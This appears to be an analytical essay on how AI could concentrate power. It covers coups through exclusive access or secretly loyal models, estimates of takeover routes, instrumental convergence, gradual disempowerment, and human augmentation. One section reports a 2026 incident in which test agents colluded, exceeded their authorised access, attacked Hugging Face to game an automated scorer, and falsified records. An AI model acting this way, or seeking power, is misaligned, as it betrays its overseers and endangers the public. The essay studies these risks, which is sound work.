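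The third danger is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the strongest systems to themselves. Unlike the other two, it does not require anyone to put AI into the army or the civil service beforehand. The group could use its systems to develop weapons without human staff who might expose the project, to take control of existing military machines, or to get better political and legal advice than its opponents. Building new weapons would be slow unless factories were already highly automated. But the group might not need to outfight a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

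These dangers reinforce each other. A chief executive with exclusive access to the best systems could use them to hide a loyalty that outside inspectors, with weaker tools, would miss. A head of state could use them to work out which military systems would obey him.

Forethought argues that the danger doesn't depend on having only one leading company, although a monopoly would make it worse. It doesn't depend on alignment either. People who had unknowingly failed to align their AI might stage a successful coup and then lose power to the systems that had helped them. If alignment did work, the new ruler could then replace his closest human allies with AI.

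### Power without a coup

A leader who already holds office may not need a coup. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* treats military seizure separately from "autocratisation", in which political leaders, elected or not, use AI to disable anyone who might challenge them. They might use better surveillance and law enforcement to subdue the opposition. In a Forethought scenario, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the government to prioritise his directives. Journalists object and officials resign, but the courts allow it. Each step in this process makes the next harder to resist, though no single step looks like the end of democracy.

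Wealth can also become political control while the constitution stays the same. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future United States in which elections continue and the candidate who promises the most material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else believes. A rule against helping with coups would not prevent this, because no coup takes place.

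The size of the group that ends up in charge depends on how it gains power. A coup can give power to one person, whereas automation by itself moves income to everyone who owns capital, a large group even if ownership is very unequal. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* therefore treats the concentration of wealth as a less extreme case than a coup. Wealth would also have to become far more concentrated than it is now. No company today earns as much as 1 percent of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' profile *Extreme power concentration*. People might also keep some kinds of income even if robots could do almost everything. EuroSafeAI's post, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, lists professions that the law protects, work that customers want a human to do, and rents from scarce assets such as land. The legal protections last only as long as workers have enough political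 influence to defend them.

### One author's estimates

Few people have tried to estimate the probability of these possibilities. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post of 26 November by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), lists the main routes and gives a probability for each. Assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and somebody solves alignment, nonplus estimates a chance of about 23 percent that a group of fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future.

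Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company account for about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third of the total. Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI or a democratic head of government joins forces with a leading AI company. The author thinks company leaders are less likely to succeed alone because their own government can notice and stop a company that is becoming too powerful.

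The author got these figures by guessing the answers to narrower questions, feeding them into a simple model, and combining the results with direct guesses about the routes. This method helps people find which step they disagree about, but the answers are no more reliable than the guesses, and nobody can check them against a record of similar cases. The author gives wide ranges, and another careful person could easily arrive at 5 percent or 50. The claim that heads of government are a bigger danger than company leaders is more useful than any of the numbers, because readers can examine the reason given for it.

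The 23 percent also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and is aligned. For somebody who gives superintelligence this century a 50 percent chance, and alignment a 50 percent chance if it comes, the overall probability is about 6 percent (0.23 × 0.5 × 0.5). The remaining 94 percent includes futures in which AI systems take power for themselves, and futures ruled by an oligarchy of 500 people, which is too large to count under the definition behind the estimate but would still exclude almost everybody from power.

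### Who has the newest systems now

AI companies use their newest models before anyone else can. *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, lists the latest public releases as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon. Better models probably existed already. Later that month, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had substantially more powerful ones, according to *We Did Warn You* (The Random Archivist, 2026). This source is a satirical blog describing the Axios report second-hand, but the claim is unsurprising because a company has to finish and test a model before releasing it.

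The gap matters most when the unreleased models help to build their successors. METR, which tests AI systems, wrote a report on Anthropic that is public only in redacted form. In a newsletter about the report, 80,000 Hours (2026) wrote that Anthropic's AI was helping to build the next model twice as fast as a year earlier. A company in this position gets a few months' use of a model before its customers do, and also makes faster progress on the next one.

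Companies also decide who gets access next. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation-state. In April the company announced Project Glasswing, an effort to head off a cybersecurity crisis. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in tiers. According to its announcement, a limited set of organisations got the model first, followed by paying customers. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

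Such tiers make sense because a model that can break into almost anything would be dangerous if everyone had it. But they also let a private company decide which institutions can defend themselves with the best tools. A 2023 essay co-written by Henry Kissinger, quoted in Gizmodo's *Technologist who control AI could gain immense political power*, suggested a similar outcome, in which the most effective machines might stay with "a small subgroup domestically" and a few superpowers internationally.

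The people who build these systems have long feared what their colleagues might do with them. In September 2017, the founders of OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, were negotiating over who would control a planned for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Elon Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's purpose was partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he feared one under Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind. They argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. In the same email, they asked Sam Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive and how it related to his political goals.

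The exchange became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The founders were bargaining over titles and shares, which gave them reasons to exaggerate, and the email is not evidence that any of them wanted to be a dictator. But Sutskever and Brockman were writing in private, five years before ChatGPT, so their fear is hard to dismiss as advertising. Altman now expresses the same fear in public. In September 2026 he wrote that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, as reported in The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*.

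### Could governments or rivals prevent it?

A government has armed police, courts and the power to shut down a data centre, and no company has anything comparable. American politicians also seem increasingly willing to use their authority over AI companies. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that the Democratic majorities elected to Congress in November 2026 will look closely at how developers test their models and decide on their uses. It also predicts hearings and subpoenas about the government's own handling of AI. But an investigation that takes a year may be too slow if AI is improving from month to month.

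Politicians must also want to restrain the companies. David Rothkopf, a former official in the Clinton administration, doubts that they will, because the technology executives they would have to regulate are so close to the president. IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (2026) reports his argument, in which he cites two recent regulatory decisions in favour of Musk's companies. The article notes that neither decision shows that Musk received improper treatment.

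A government willing and able to control AI companies solves only part of the problem, because it can also take over a company or make a deal with its leader. An alliance of that kind is one of the two largest routes in the estimates by nonplus. Asked on CBS in September 2026 whether he would give up the technology to the government, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that a single government could abuse it just as easily as a single company could, and suggested some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the exchange and objects that nobody voted for the project. Anthropic once helped consult about 1,000 Americans on the principles its AI should follow, but the company decided what to ask and what to do with the answers.

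Rivals might catch up before anyone could exploit a lead, depending on the size of the lead and the speed of progress. They might also steal the leader's models. Paul Christiano, who is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks security at the leading companies is too weak to prevent this. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a good chance that if one of these companies built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, the system or the methods behind it would leak. Theft would end the leader's monopoly, but the thief would most likely be another powerful state, so most people would be no better off.

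Open models widen access, but the EuroSafeAI post notes that running AI on a large scale still requires hardware from a handful of companies, including the chip designer Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Someone running a free model on one computer can't match an organisation that runs a million copies.

To dominate his own citizens, a head of state needs better AI than his domestic opponents have, and AI systems that follow his orders in place of reluctant officials. He doesn't need better AI than other countries have, so two superpowers could keep competing while power became extremely concentrated inside each of them.

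### Could AI strengthen the checks on power?

AI might also help citizens restrain their leaders. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) imagines people using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own earlier statements. These checks now take time and expertise, so making them easier could leave politicians with less to gain from dishonest arguments. Page sets this hopeful scenario beside one that resembles George Orwell's *1984*. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that AI already gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption much harder to hide.

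These benefits are most likely where people can act on what they learn. Informed voters can remove a corrupt government, and informed strikers can put pressure on one that needs workers. If automation removes the need for workers and elections no longer decide anything important, people might know a great deal about their rulers but be unable to act on it. AI tools for citizens would therefore do the most good early on, while governments still need people's work and votes.

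### The charge that the warnings serve the companies

Some critics argue that talk of superintelligence serves the power that technology companies already have. James O'Sullivan made this argument in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025). In his view, if people believe a machine with almost unlimited abilities is coming, the companies building it look indispensable and the public pays less attention to what they are doing now.

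Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions a suspicion that executives call for a slowdown to limit their spending in a race that none of them can win. The article argues that such theories have distracted people from examining the risks. It questions precise-looking probabilities of disaster and finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition. But it also points out that software doesn't have to be autonomous to do terrible damage, and that governments and criminals can use it as a tool. That is enough reason to worry about who controls the strongest systems, even if AI never acts on its own.

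O'Sullivan is right that a prediction can be useful to the people who make it, but this doesn't show that it is false. His concern is also compatible with the fear of concentrated power. If a few companies already have too much influence, there is more reason to worry about what they might do with much better AI. His criticism is stronger against the proposed remedies, since the leading companies could help write safety rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

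### What could prevent a seizure of power

Forethought recommends that AI projects share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has them to itself. A legislature or court with access to the best systems would have a better chance of noticing and resisting a plot to seize power. But wider access also helps terrorists and criminals. Ball argues that a society has the wrong balance of power if any malicious individual can easily harm millions of people or if one company controls the basic structure of the economy. Giving access to a limited number of public institutions, with strict security, seems a reasonable compromise, but somebody has to choose the institutions, and a government planning to entrench itself would favor those loyal to it.

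Developers could also train AI to refuse to help with a coup. Forethought recommends writing this into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave, along with a requirement to obey the law. Such a rule could be very effective because all copies of a model have the same training. A would-be dictator whose AI soldiers all refused his orders would be worse off than one with a human army, where some soldiers usually obey. But one change in training could remove the rule from every copy at once, so Forethought also recommends security measures that even a company's senior executives can't override. A requirement to obey the law does little against a leader who can change the law or appoint the judges.

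Audits could help to enforce these rules. Inspectors would examine a model, its training data and its training code for signs of hidden loyalty. They would need independence, full access and tools nearly as good as the developer's own. Some outside scrutiny already exists. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz refers to OpenAI's "somewhat embedded evaluators", and METR has reported on Anthropic, although the public can't read the whole report. Employees could also give warning, but 80,000 Hours, in November 2026, accused Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as a group, of dubious firings and new clauses that gag staff.

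For military AI, Forethought suggests buying from several suppliers. If each supplier has an independent 10 percent chance of selling systems with a hidden loyalty, going from one supplier to three lowers the chance that all of them do from 10 to 0.1 percent, but raises the chance that at least one does from 10 to 27 percent. If a fraction of the armed forces is enough for a coup, using more suppliers could make one more likely. Using several suppliers helps only if the systems without hidden loyalties can intervene against the others and have the authority to do so. It doesn't protect against a head of state who commands all the systems, so Forethought also proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The EuroSafeAI post similarly suggests that important actions should need approval from several parties.

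The main recent US attempt at a remedy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. According to reports by the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. An auditor with full access could make it harder for a chief executive to build a secretly loyal system. But the accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and Trump said he would choose the person who oversees it. It therefore does not restrain the president, even though heads of government may be the greater danger.

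Kokotajlo doesn't think self-regulation is enough. Burg and Jekielek report that he wants governments to require the largest companies to slow down and move resources from automated AI development to medical research and serving customers. This would reduce the advantage a company can build in private. Kokotajlo argues that it would also slow China, because much of China's progress follows from American progress. If he is wrong about China, the policy would make an autocracy more likely to take the lead, which is the other of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimates.

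Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many protections on the way to seizing power. It still thinks they are worth having, partly because one person acting alone can't remove some of them, such as contract terms that the software enforces. Some leaders may also never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. Today's powerful people also have a selfish reason to agree to strong protections, since none of them can be sure that they will win. This reason disappears once somebody expects to win, so Forethought wants the protections in place before AI can give meaningful help with a coup.

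## AI systems themselves as the holders of power

Audits, approval rules and shared access to models restrain the people who give AI systems orders. They help much less if the systems themselves gain power. AI systems could stop following orders and take power, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions that human orders hardly matter, with each step looking sensible at the time.

### Why an AI system might seek power

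An AI system would not have to be conscious or hate anyone to seek power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that control over resources might help it achieve some other objective. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Its best-known advocates are the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012). A robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off, so almost any task gives it a reason to keep running. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because a machine with a different goal would make fewer. Money, energy, computing power, information and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal.

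In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) sets out the premises that lead from this idea to disaster. He uses "agent" to mean, roughly, a system that has goals in the outside world and does whatever it believes will best achieve them.

1. Power is useful for most final goals, so agents tend to seek it unless something prevents them.
2. Developers can't be very confident, before they release a new agent, that they have removed this tendency.
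3. An agent with superhuman abilities that sought power would be a catastrophic threat to humanity.

The second premise holds if high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goals and if alignment is hard. The third is plausible because such an agent would probably succeed in gaining power. It might then use that power for something that left no room for people, or kill or enslave them so that they couldn't threaten it. Tarsney isn't sure how hard alignment will be, and he defends only the first premise.

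Other philosophers had challenged even the claim that power is useful. Dmitri Gallow observed that if "power" just means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then the claim is true but uninteresting. David Thorstad argued that several mathematical theorems about power-seeking give little support to fears of catastrophe. Tarsney agrees that these theorems depend on narrow assumptions, such as that an agent adds up rewards over time, and he tries to do without those assumptions.

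He measures an agent's power by the range of "lotteries" it can bring about. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he imagines drawing them at random, without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling any goal out. He then proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would even take some risk to get there. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get much the same result by doing nothing.

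Real choices are rarely this clean, because most of them open some options and close others. Suppose that there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12 and leave each of the others at 1 in 12. Which position is better depends on what the agent wants, as these expected values (on a scale from 0 to 1) show:

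| Agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with every outcome but one | 1 | 0.92 |
| Content with only one outcome | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In many situations, therefore, instrumental convergence cannot be used to predict their choices.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, serves an agent at least as well as any other position, whatever its goals are. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the argument for AI power-seeking predicts behaviour much better if AI agents have a good chance of gaining such power. It may be of little use for predicting how agents behave in a world of many rivals, where none can hope for anything close to absolute power, and where seeking more power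 is risky and closes off other attractive options.

Yudkowsky's comparison between trading and taking over rests on a simple rule, which also shows how much the size of the prize matters. Let v be the value an agent expects if it leaves power alone, w the value of a successful bid for power, and p the chance of success. If a failed bid is worth nothing, the agent gains by trying when

p × w > v

An agent with little to lose might have a v of 0.05. If success would bring absolute power, worth 1, the agent should try with any chance above 5 percent. If success would only raise its prospects to 0.06, it needs a chance above 83 percent. So the size of the advantage within reach affects how likely an AI system is to attempt a takeover, as well as whether the attempt would work. A world in which no system can gain a decisive advantage is safer on both counts, provided the systems don't combine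 against everyone else. But good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a strong one would behave, because the weak system may have had too little to gain from an attempt.

An AI system's goals aren't random, because developers try to train it to be helpful and to accept limits, and they might manage to instil a direct aversion to seeking power. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the choice of topping. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, so a great deal depends on how well the training works.

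### What AI agents did in July 2026

Some evidence about this comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test. It meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. According to OpenAI, an agent had already gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June. Heavy agent traffic caused an outage on 4 July, and the company paused some tests until 7 July.

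The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing mark, and METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but held back because they thought the scorer would check how they had got them, though OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check.

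The agents' behaviour fits instrumental convergence in a limited way. To pass a test, they acquired information, access and allies that nobody had authorised. Of the 533 agents that had been using the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in, although METR says they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. METR saw only small-scale falsification, and the agents' written reasoning about it always concerned the scorer, not human overseers.

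But some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which is odd for a system trying only to maximise its own score. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to cooperate in some cases, which might explain this. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and did not take part, according to a passage that a reader quoted under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of the report.

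None of this shows a drive for lasting control. The aim METR describes was to pass a test, and it would have ended with the test. When Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, some that were still running noted that their access had stopped working and decided to wait. These agents also had no prospect of absolute power, so on Tarsney's analysis their behaviour is weak evidence of what agents with such a prospect would do.

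METR's investigation doesn't rule out such a drive either, because it did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators did not study the period after 13 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. They had to rely on AI to read most of the material, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that took part in the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should also examine whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, which could take weeks or months.

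One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". That seems fair even if the systems had no drive for control, because any plan to have AI systems check one another depends on them acting independently, and in this case hundreds of them began working together within days.

### Losing power without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. States, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well today, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because all three depend on people's work. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI did the work instead, institutions would have less reason to give people what they want, and people would be less able to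 insist on it.

One example is a state that comes to tax AI profits instead of wages. Suppose a government raises 70 of every 100 units of revenue from wages and 10 from AI profits. A policy that increases wages by 10 percent brings in 7 units, while one that increases AI profits by 10 percent brings in only 1. The government therefore has a financial reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. If companies then replace most of their workers, so that wages provide 10 units and AI profits 70, spending on good schools brings in little revenue, while a new power station for data centres pays for itself.

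The change can then reinforce itself without any official or machine planning it. As the government spends less on people and more on AI, workers fall further behind the machines and companies replace more of them. Government revenue then depends even more on AI, which makes officials more willing to listen to the companies that supply it. Those companies can also pay for campaigns and media that present the change as progress. Citizens still vote, but they can no longer put pressure on the government by threatening to strike or withhold taxes. Officials come to rely on AI to draft laws, forecast their effects and run the agencies, because governments that do so get better results. Eventually nobody can overrule the systems without bringing the state to a halt.

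*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, also compares the AI-funded state with oil states. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is doubtful for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries better illustrate a different danger, that a rich government can keep people fairly comfortable while giving them little say. The paper calls for governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to care about their citizens. The revenue could support people who have lost their jobs, but it would also make the state more dependent on AI, so the tax would address citizens' poverty but not their loss of influence.

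David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that alignment alone would not solve the problem. Even if every AI system served the person or group it was supposed to, he said, civilisation as a whole might still head towards outcomes nobody wanted, such as "growth for growth's sake". This can happen wherever people compete. For example, a minister whose AI faithfully advises her that automation is harming citizens may still go ahead with it, because a rival state will gain if she holds back. Alignment would still help, since people could tell obedient AI systems to protect their interests, and the minister could ask hers to work out an agreement with the rival.

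### Would people resist?

The main published criticism is that people would resist this. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) accepts that *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh improve on purely technical forecasts. But he argues that both count only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out protest, conflict and reform, so society in these scenarios slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

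People also react to what they expect. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could likewise set off upheaval before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity", to distinguish it from the technological one.

He is right that a smooth decline is only one possibility. In the tax example, workers who saw what was coming could demand a share in AI companies while the state still needed the tax on their wages. But resistance can fail, and the conflict he expects could be disastrous or give a small group a chance to seize power. His criticism makes gradual disempowerment harder to predict, but it doesn't show that people would keep control.

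People might also not want to resist. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment is hard to notice, because culture shapes the preferences by which people judge cultural change. If AI slowly altered what people found meaningful or worth defending, they would experience this as a change of taste, not a loss. Boycotts and elections would be little use against a harm that nobody felt. The argument is reasonable for entertainment or companionship but much weaker for jobs and taxes, since people notice when they lose their income. It is also hard to test, because a contented public would look the same whether AI had captured its values or served it well.

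Researchers can at least look for early signs of disempowerment in individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, looks for cases in which an assistant leads someone to a distorted picture of reality, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Following an assistant's advice doesn't count by itself. The study describes the gradual disempowerment discussed by Kulveit and colleagues as more permanent and structural than these individual cases, because people shut out of the economy and culture would have fewer ways to act on their values even if their judgement was intact. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI, which would leave some time to respond.

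Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing authority to AI isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people keep a realistic way to take it back. A state funded by AI would meet this test if voters could still replace the government, the government could switch to other systems, and enough people still knew how to run essential services. Losing any one of these would be a warning, and it could happen well before life felt worse.

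### Human and machine rulers compared

If a takeover happens, it matters whether an AI system or a small human group using AI is behind it. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking the human group would be worse, though he presents his argument as a rough note. He argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers can watch an AI system throughout training and reward it only for behaving well. He also found the AI models of early 2025 kinder and more honest than people. A commenter on the LessWrong version recalled that several people there had already concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

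The relevant comparison is between the humans and AI systems that would actually seize power. Those AI systems could be worse than the humans even if AI systems are better on average, because, as Davidson points out, AI values could vary more widely than human ones. Suppose that moral character follows a bell curve, with humans averaging 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those below −2 seize power, the humans who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6.

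Davidson doubts that this is the right way to model it, because whether someone seizes power may depend less on how good their goals are than on whether they respect laws and accept correction. If so, an AI takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make the system accept correction, and its other values might still be fairly good.

A human clique is more likely to be cruel than a machine with strange goals. People can be sadistic or vengeful, and those who seize power are more likely than most to be callous and self-obsessed. The machine might kill people who were in its way, but it would gain nothing from tormenting anyone. Davidson adds that a secure ruler with limitless wealth would have less reason to mistreat others, so some usurpers might behave better after they had won. This would not protect people whose ruler enjoys cruelty for its own sake.

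Rule by an AI system is more likely than rule by a person to leave the future empty of value. Most people care about love, friendship and games, so even a selfish human ruler would probably preserve some of what makes life good. Future AI systems may be trained mostly on automated tasks that reward steady progress and finished work, and Davidson accepts that they might use the future for something almost worthless to humans. He still expects them to have goals that people could recognise and to create a good deal of value. The July 2026 incident is a reason to be less optimistic, because hundreds of agents put a test result ahead of what they recognised as right.

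An AI that seized power would probably be harder to correct than a human dictator, though neither would be easy. The AI would have taken power against its makers' wishes, and almost any goal would give it a reason to stop people from changing that goal. A human dictator can have second thoughts, listen to a friend or lose interest in power. Correction becomes less likely if he surrounds himself with AI systems that always agree with him, or records his current values for them to enforce after his death. He is also more likely than the AI to make enormous mistakes, unless he follows good advice from AI.

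A human who seized power through AI might not keep it. Forethought warns that misaligned systems could turn on the people they had helped, and even a ruler with loyal systems could gradually lose control. In a passage quoted by his interviewer, Wiblin, Duvenaud asks how kings who had once owned everything and held absolute power became figureheads. Duvenaud also mentions the English aristocracy, which owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth that followed.

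The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. Merchants and ministers had aims of their own and gained from weakening the king, whereas loyal AI systems would have no such aims and nothing to gain. The new wealth also grew outside the king's control, but this ruler would own the source of his. He would be most at risk of losing control to his AI if he had powerful rivals, because he would fall behind them unless he let it act faster than he could follow. A ruler with no rivals would have a better chance of staying in charge, though only he would benefit from that. He could slow down, keep decisions simple enough to understand and replace any system he distrusted.

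## Augmented humans as the holders of power

A ruler who can't follow what his AI systems are doing may rule in name only. Some people hope to avoid this by making humans capable enough to keep up with the machines, whether by selecting or altering genes, connecting brains to computers, or copying whole brains into computers. These methods differ greatly in how much ability they might add and how soon.

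### Genetic selection and other biological enhancement

In 2002 Bostrom thought that genetic engineering would soon let parents give their children genes that correlate with intellectual capacity. The simplest method uses in vitro fertilisation. A clinic tests the DNA of several embryos and implants the one with the highest predicted score. The expected gain over an embryo picked at random is roughly

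i × r × s

Here i is how far the best embryo in the batch stands above the average, in standard deviations, r is the correlation between predicted and actual scores among siblings, and s is the standard deviation of siblings' scores. For ten embryos, i is about 1.54. If r is 0.2 and s is 12 IQ points (both illustrative figures), the gain is 3.7 points. Testing a hundred embryos would raise the gain to about 6 points, and doubling r instead would raise it to 7.4.

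Even a much larger gain would arrive slowly, since a child conceived at the end of 2026 won't turn 25 until 2052. Some companies already sell genetic scores for embryos, but no child selected this way for intelligence is old enough to show how the method affects adult intelligence. Editing genes could in principle achieve more than selection, but intelligence depends on a great many genetic variants with tiny effects, and biologists have yet to identify most of them.

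### Brain-computer interfaces

An implant could help an adult straight away. Elon Musk thinks humans and machines will become one, according to *The Merge*, Vance's magazine story about the first patient of Musk's company Neuralink. Neuralink's present device has the more modest purpose of letting paralysed people use a computer or a robotic arm. It records activity in the parts of the brain that control the hands and arms and turns it into commands.

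By late January 2026, 21 people had Neuralink's implant, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's own announcements. Several could control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, about as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse. Some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. By November, more than 30 people had received implants. That month the FDA, the American drug regulator, allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) says the trial will enrol people severely paralysed by the nerve disease ALS and follow them for 24 months.

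These results matter a great deal to the patients, but the implants restore ordinary abilities rather than add new ones. At 10 bits per second, a person would need about 25 years to send one gigabyte. A device that could also write information into the brain at high speed would come closer to augmentation, but its owner would still have to understand the information. If an AI system interpreted it for her, she would depend on that system as much as a ruler depends on an adviser he can't check.

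### Whole-brain emulation

Emulation, which could also preserve a founder's values, promises far more, because software can run faster than a brain and anyone with the hardware can copy it. It requires three things: recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its connections, and a computer model that combines the two. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed progress on all three. It found that nobody had yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. The largest finely detailed map of human tissue covered about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

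In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, the largest such map so far. The map covers over 166,000 neurons (Leong 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). A human brain has about 86 billion, or 500,000 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues put the recent cost of mapping zebrafish larvae at about 100 dollars per neuron, down from an estimated 16,500 dollars for the first worm mapped. Even at 100 dollars per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost about 8.6 trillion dollars. The images would fill more than 2 zettabytes (2 trillion gigabytes) before compression.

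A map of a brain's wiring isn't yet a mind. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and showed a virtual insect moving about. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that, two weeks later, researchers connected the wiring of a nematode worm to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk, so a walking virtual fly doesn't prove that a fly's brain is in control. Eon's head of engineering conceded that the company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes stricter tests, such as whether the model's internal activity matches that of a living fly and whether it carries the memories of a particular individual.

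Researchers at Fudan University in China have also simulated a brain with as many neurons as a human's. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that the 2024 simulation used 14,000 graphics chips and took around ten hours to cover about five minutes of brain activity. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells. The essay nonetheless predicts the first human emulation within the next few decades, and cites cheaper methods that might map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That forecast is plausible if the field attracts enough money and talent, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

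### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects these technologies to combine. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will link neurons to computers, and that the machine part of each person's mind will grow until it does nearly all the thinking. He dates the Singularity to 2045, and kept that date in a 2024 sequel. He divides history into six epochs, and predicts that in the last one this merged intelligence will spread outwards from Earth and turn ordinary matter into a medium for thought, until the universe "wakes up". The speed of light would limit how fast it could spread, unless somebody found a way round it.

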